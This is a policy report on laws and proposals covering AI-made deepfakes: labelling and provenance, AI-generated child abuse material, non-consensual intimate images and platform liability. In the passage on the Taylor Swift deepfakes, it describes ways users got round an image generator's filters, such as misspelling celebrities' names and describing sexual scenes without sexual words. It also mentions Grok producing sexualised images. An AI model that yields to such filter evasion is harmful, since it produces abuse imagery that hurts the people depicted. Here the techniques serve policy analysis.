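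Posts on social media also suggest that the fakes that matter most are less likely to have labels. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for words linked to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They examined 500 posts by hand and identified 75 deepfakes under the EU's definition, which does not require an intent to deceive. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes from the risk searches had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

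Posts found through AI-related searches generally had higher labelling rates. People who openly describe a picture as AI-made may be more willing to label it or less inclined to strip its metadata, but the researchers could not confirm either explanation. Forty-three posts is also a small number, and they may not include the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted only posts that showed clear signs of manipulation.

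### Whether labels survive sharing

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files in September, and 24 hours later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

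| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The improvement is probably real, but these figures can't show how large it is. The tests used different generators, and the September test used only one account and a few files.

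Some failures occur because companies write their labels in different formats. Meta marks its AI images with a metadata property from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. A shared format doesn't guarantee recognition, though. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses, but it missed both OpenAI files in the September test even though they carried valid C2PA records.

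Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a machine-readable record of its own AI label. If a viewer saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere, the second platform will often have little to identify it as AI-made. This is the best practical reason to combine metadata with a watermark, as Microsoft's researchers suggest.

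### What viewers make of a label

Viewers can miss a label even when a post has one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest.

Labels that people do see have some effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers showed a text article to a representative sample of British adults and told half that it was AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Microsoft's proposed duty would not cover text, and viewers may react differently to a video. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings.

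Labelling some items may also make the others look more trustworthy. The research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this an implied truth effect and reports that it persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The effect could do real damage because two thirds of the risky deepfakes in the September study were unlabelled. A viewer who has learned to expect labels may take an unlabelled video as genuine, an inference that C2PA cannot support.

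An AI label doesn't show whether an image is being used honestly either. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, points out that they explain how an image was made, not why. A charity may illustrate a true claim with an AI-made image, and a swindler may put a false caption on a real photograph. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, some experiments have found that labels reduce belief in true claims as well as false ones.

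Wrong labels are harder to correct than they should be. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal an AI label wrongly applied to human-made work. These errors matter to creators because studies report that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label. YouTube says its labels do not affect recommendations or advertising income, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, but it can't control how viewers react to them.

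### Speech, privacy and Microsoft's own interest

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and visible labels are the most open to challenge on this ground. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parody could fill the whole screen. A hidden record of origin would not interfere with the parody. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, courts have allowed the government to require plain factual disclosures in advertising, but a generated image is often not an advertisement, so a court might apply a stricter test. Microsoft's request is fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge because it focuses on metadata that providers attach.

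Privacy is harder to settle, because a detailed record can reveal who took a picture and when, which could endanger someone documenting abuses by an army or the police. Microsoft replied in the white paper that C2PA has methods for handling anonymity, and that citizen reporters have already used them to send signed pictures of war crimes. Microsoft has since released an open-source prototype of techniques that protect the signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable. But a viewer who doesn't know who signed a picture has less reason to trust it.

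Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It helped found C2PA, sits on its steering committee and has attached C2PA records to some AI images since late 2023, so a labelling law would impose costs on rivals that Microsoft has already paid. Microsoft declined to ask for C2PA by name, but that only partly resolves the concern. The white paper gives C2PA as its example of a relevant technical standard, and a law that refers to industry standards in general will tend to favour the one most large companies use. California's SB 1000, for instance, defines provenance data by reference to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

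But the specification is open, and C2PA had more than 180 industry members by mid-2024, including Google, Sony and Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft would gain more from a law that named C2PA than from the one it requested. The greater danger is that lawmakers treat a C2PA record as proof that media is authentic.

### The law in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted a general duty to label AI-made media, but California has. Compliance Week describes California as the first state to enforce rules of this kind.

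The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It initially applied to generators with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers had to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. The act did not cover text.

SB 1000 rewrote much of this on 30 September, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act now covers generators of any size that are publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. Providers no longer have to offer the visible label. The hidden disclosure must still identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation or alteration, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".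 Ordinary metadata would fail that test because a screenshot removes it, so providers will probably need watermarks too. The disclosure duty applies only as far as technically feasible, so its extent is open to dispute.

Providers must still offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made a file. Soon after the August start date, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a test by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS. The testers found tools for only six of the thirteen companies they examined, and Indicator reported that they had fooled all but one of those tools.

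California has also adopted a version of Microsoft's proposed ban on stripping labels from AI-made media. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a prohibition on deleting digital watermarks, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The European Union divides the duty between those who build AI systems and those who use them. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. This has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market from that date, and since 2 December to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Since August, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has had to disclose it visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this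 exemption could cover a large share of social media users. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

Neither law yet firmly requires platforms to read and display the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures that the largest platforms could take against serious risks, but does not make them compulsory. From 1 January 2027, California's 2025 amendment, AB 853, will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. These platforms must also not knowingly strip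 such data where they can avoid it, whether or not they mean to deceive anyone. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must give users of new devices the option to embed a hidden record in what they capture.

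## AI-made child abuse material and intimate images

Microsoft's third request concerned AI-made child abuse material and intimate images, which can do harm without deceiving anyone. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if it carries a provenance label and every viewer knows it is fake.

The law treats the two kinds of material in Microsoft's request differently. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is unlawful whatever the context, and a child cannot consent to it. Whether an image is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on consent, so an adult's nude photograph is lawful if that person agreed to its publication. A sexual image that a teenager makes of a classmate can be both CSAM and NCII.

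Microsoft's white paper cited a 2019 report by Sensity AI, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those showed women. That report predates today's image generators. The white paper also cited research by Graphika suggesting that websites for synthetic non-consensual intimate images had 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Many of these sites offer "nudify" tools, which alter an ordinary photograph to make the person in it appear naked.

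### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft asked the states to make it a crime to knowingly create or distribute realistic CSAM, including AI-made images, or to attempt to generate it. It also asked Congress for an expert commission on AI and child exploitation, as the attorneys general of 54 states and territories had done in September 2023.

Microsoft made two further requests, on detection and testing. For detection, it wanted express permission to train detectors on CSAM that companies lawfully retain. Companies usually find CSAM with fingerprinting tools such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009. These tools miss newly generated images because nobody has registered them yet, and software that can recognise new images has to learn from examples. The REPORT Act of 2024 had already required companies to preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days,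 but it did not expressly permit them to train on it.

An employee who prompts an image model for CSAM to test its safeguards may commit a crime if the safeguards fail. Federal law gives a defence to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them, but a systematic test could produce far more. Microsoft asked Congress for "appropriate legal clarity" so that companies could run these tests.

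As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have granted either request. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised companies and child-safety groups test models for this purpose. Authorisation seems safer than a general exemption, which anyone caught with such images could try to invoke.

Microsoft wanted a federal crime covering non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), both real and synthetic. Prosecutors would have to prove that the offender acted knowingly, but not that the offender intended to distress the victim. Some state laws required that intent, so they did not cover people who shared images for money or to amuse their friends.

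Microsoft endorsed two bills. The SHIELD Act, by Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Cornyn, would have made it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, by Representative Joseph Morelle and a group of senators, would have made it a crime to disclose digitally altered intimate images and let victims sue. It also protected services that made voluntary, good-faith efforts to restrict such images. The Senate passed the SHIELD Act in July 2024, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

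### Images that show no real child

The First Amendment limits how much the law can restrict images that show no real child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children because the images record a child's abuse and selling them rewards the abuser. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish people for possessing such images, even at home.

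Those reasons depend on a real victim. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show a minor. The government had argued that abusers use such images to seduce children, that the images encourage abuse, and that a ban would shrink the market for real material. It also feared that prosecutors would no longer be able to prove which images were real. The Court rejected every argument. It found the market argument implausible because few pornographers would risk prison by abusing children if they could use computer-made images instead.

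In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court did not rule on "morphed" images, which alter innocent pictures of real children to look sexual, but it noted that they affect real children's interests. A nudified photograph of a classmate is a morphed image, so its maker could not rely on the decision as someone who makes images of an invented child could.

Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Constitution generally doesn't protect obscenity, but people have a right to possess it at home under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

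The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, which Microsoft cited in the white paper, tested how these decisions fit together. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop and used it to make sexual images of children who do not exist. They charged him with producing and distributing obscene images, sending them to a minor and possessing them. The district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

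According to the opinion, published in full as Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government largely repeated its 2002 arguments about grooming, encouragement, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying such an old precedent to modern image generators, but a lower court cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

Two of the three judges wrote separately to say that Supreme Court guidance would help. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for AI-made material might increase demand for real material to train models on. This argument is more promising than the old ones because it involves real victims, but prosecutors would need evidence for it, and the record in this case contained too little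 for the judges to assess it.

| Material | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real children | Crime | Crime (*Osborne*) |
| Obscene images of invented children | Crime under the 2003 law | Protected (*Anderegg*, in the Seventh Circuit) |
| Images of invented children that are not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
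| Obscene images of adults | States and Congress can ban it | Protected (*Stanley*) |

Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and the ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Hayes, 2026) reported an advocate's concern about investigations in Missouri, but that state is in the Eighth Circuit. There, the court in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. The two decisions are compatible because receiving an image is a different offence from keeping it at home. Prosecutors can often charge someone who downloads such material with receipt.

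*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law on virtual CSAM. No further appeal in the case had been reported by early December.

*Anderegg* does not affect Microsoft's proposal to the states, which called for punishing creation and distribution and did not mention possession. *Free Speech Coalition* is a bigger obstacle, because Microsoft's wording covered "realistic" CSAM without requiring it to be obscene, and a state law in those terms would be open to challenge when no real child is involved. Adding an obscenity requirement would make prosecution only slightly harder, since a jury would probably find most photorealistic depictions of child abuse obscene.

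The states have largely done what Microsoft wanted. California's bill, still pending when the white paper came out, became law in September 2024. By August 2025, the advocacy group Enough Abuse had counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM.

### What the reports to NCMEC count

NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024, up from the 4,700 that Microsoft cited for 2023, and more than a million in 2025. These numbers do not measure how many AI-made abuse images exist, because a report can concern a real photograph that someone uploaded to an AI tool.

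Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it collected to train AI. Those images may well show real children and may predate AI image generators. The jump from 2024 to 2025 therefore mainly reflects one company's search of its training data. The earlier rise from 4,700 to 67,000 is stronger evidence of growing misuse, although companies may also have become better at recognising and reporting it.

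The Amazon reports support Microsoft's case for legal clarity. A developer needs to be able to search its training data and test the resulting model without fear of prosecution.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress met the main part of Microsoft's request on intimate images within ten months. According to Mondaq, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both authentic images and those made or altered with AI. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it in June 2024, shortly before Microsoft endorsed the other two bills.

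The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. An AI-made image counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one, much the same test that the AI Fraud Accountability Act would apply to faked voices and faces. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for one of a minor. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime. The Act exempts images of adults that are a matter of public concern.

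For images of adults, prosecutors must prove either that the offender intended to cause harm or that publication did cause it. Psychological and reputational harm both count. This is close to what Microsoft wanted, because a man who posts a fake nude as a joke can still be guilty if the woman in it is harmed. For images of minors, prosecutors must prove that the offender meant to humiliate or harass the child or to gratify someone's sexual desire. They don't need that proof under the CSAM laws, which cover the most explicit of these images.

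The biggest gap is that the Act does not penalize creating NCII, although Microsoft had called for penalties for both making and distributing it. A man who nudifies a colleague's photograph and shows it to nobody does not violate the Act.

The Act also gives platforms a duty that was not among Microsoft's recommendations on intimate images. Websites and apps that host users' content must let people request the removal of such images, and must take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has enforced this since 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

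Enforcement has begun, mostly with warnings. The FTC wrote to twelve companies that offer nudify tools, saying they appeared to be violating the Act. The letter was not a formal finding, and it focused on the lack of a removal process. A nudify service could set one up and keep producing images, since most victims won't learn that an image exists until someone shares it. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No report of an FTC lawsuit under the Act had appeared by early December.

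The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when it seized web domains that had published forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which lobbied for the Act, welcomed the first such seizures in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. A seizure works against a site that would ignore removal requests, though the site's operators may return at a new address.

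### Wrongful removals

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, fear that platforms will delete lawful material to be safe. The Act does give platforms an incentive to do this, because they risk a large penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The person who posted the image has no statutory right to contest the removal, whereas US copyright law lets users file a counter-notice.

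Someone could use the removal process to suppress a newsworthy photograph or consensual adult material. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal rules. Critics also worry that the government will enforce the Act selectively. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use it himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters of a removal deadline cite the case of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her and shared them on Snapchat. With no deadline in force, the images stayed up for about nine months, until Cruz's office intervened. A platform that removes a lawful picture by mistake can restore it, but nobody can recall an intimate image after thousands of people have saved it.

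Victims' advocates do not all agree. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery for years, welcomed the new crime but warned that the removal process could be misused. It also objected to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves, which might protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner.

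The 48-hour deadline is reasonable, but the lack of an appeal is hard to defend. Congress could let users contest a removal while the image stays offline, which would not delay relief for victims. There seems to be no published data yet on how often platforms remove lawful images under the Act.

### Letting victims sue

Microsoft supported giving victims a right to sue, as well as criminal penalties. Victims of real NCII gained a federal right to sue in 2022, and the DEFIANCE Act would extend it to victims of sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over thousands of sexualised images on Elon Musk's platform X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Users had made many of the images with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI.

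The bill would let victims sue anyone who knowingly produces a sexual forgery, distributes it, solicits and receives it, or possesses it with intent to distribute it, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), from Representative Ocasio-Cortez's office. It would therefore cover creating a forgery, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Damages could reach $250,000, and victims would have ten years to sue. The bill creates no liability for platforms, and the House had not voted on it six months after the Senate did, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. No report of a House vote had appeared by early December.

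Even with such a law, victims may find it hard to sue, as Aikey (2026) discusses in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*. A victim has to identify the offender, who is often anonymous, and pay a lawyer, and a teenage defendant may have no money.

The NO FAKES Act would instead give everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. A singer could therefore sue over an unauthorised AI duet even if it was neither sexual nor fraudulent. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, with support from Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology companies (S&P Global, 2026). A property right is better suited to performers who sell their likeness than to victims of non-consensual intimate images, who mainly want nobody to make or share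 the images.

### Companies that make the tools

Microsoft made its proposals a few months after people misused its image generator. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views. The news site 404 Media traced images of this kind to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer and shared ways around its filters, such as misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, but it strengthened the filters.

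Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had warned the company the month before that he believed he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer. Jones said Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and that Microsoft's lawyers then told him to delete a public letter about the problem. Microsoft replied that his techniques did not bypass its filters. In March 2024 Jones wrote to the FTC that Designer still produced violent and sexualised images, and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

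Some misuse is harder for a company to prevent. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and then sold access. Two months later it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that people who bought access had generated intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft could sue under existing law against computer intrusion, but the women in the images could not, because nobody had broken into their computers.

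These cases test Microsoft's support for a good-faith exception, a provision in the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act that the company called "common-sense". Part of its argument is sound. No filter catches everything, and a company liable for every failure might stop looking for failures, because each one it found could become evidence against it. The exception would still leave nudify apps liable, since making these images is the service they sell.

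But a good-faith standard tests motive, so a company that means well could meet it and still be careless. In the Swift case, Microsoft could have cited its filters as evidence of good faith, and the outcome might then have depended on how seriously it took Jones's warning. Congress could instead protect companies that take reasonable care, which would mean testing models before release and promptly fixing reported weaknesses. This standard would be fairer to victims, but it would also require legal protection for testing, which Congress has not yet provided.

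Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) report that several people have sued xAI over sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok, and that xAI has in turn sued a user. Musk had said that people who misused Grok would face consequences, but he had also joined the trend by asking it for a picture of himself in a bikini. Blaming only users overlooks xAI's power to block such requests, which it can do far more cheaply than victims can pursue each user.

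Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but considers the ban overbroad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". General image editors can also remove clothing from photographs, so a ban on the technology risks covering tools that people mostly use for lawful work.
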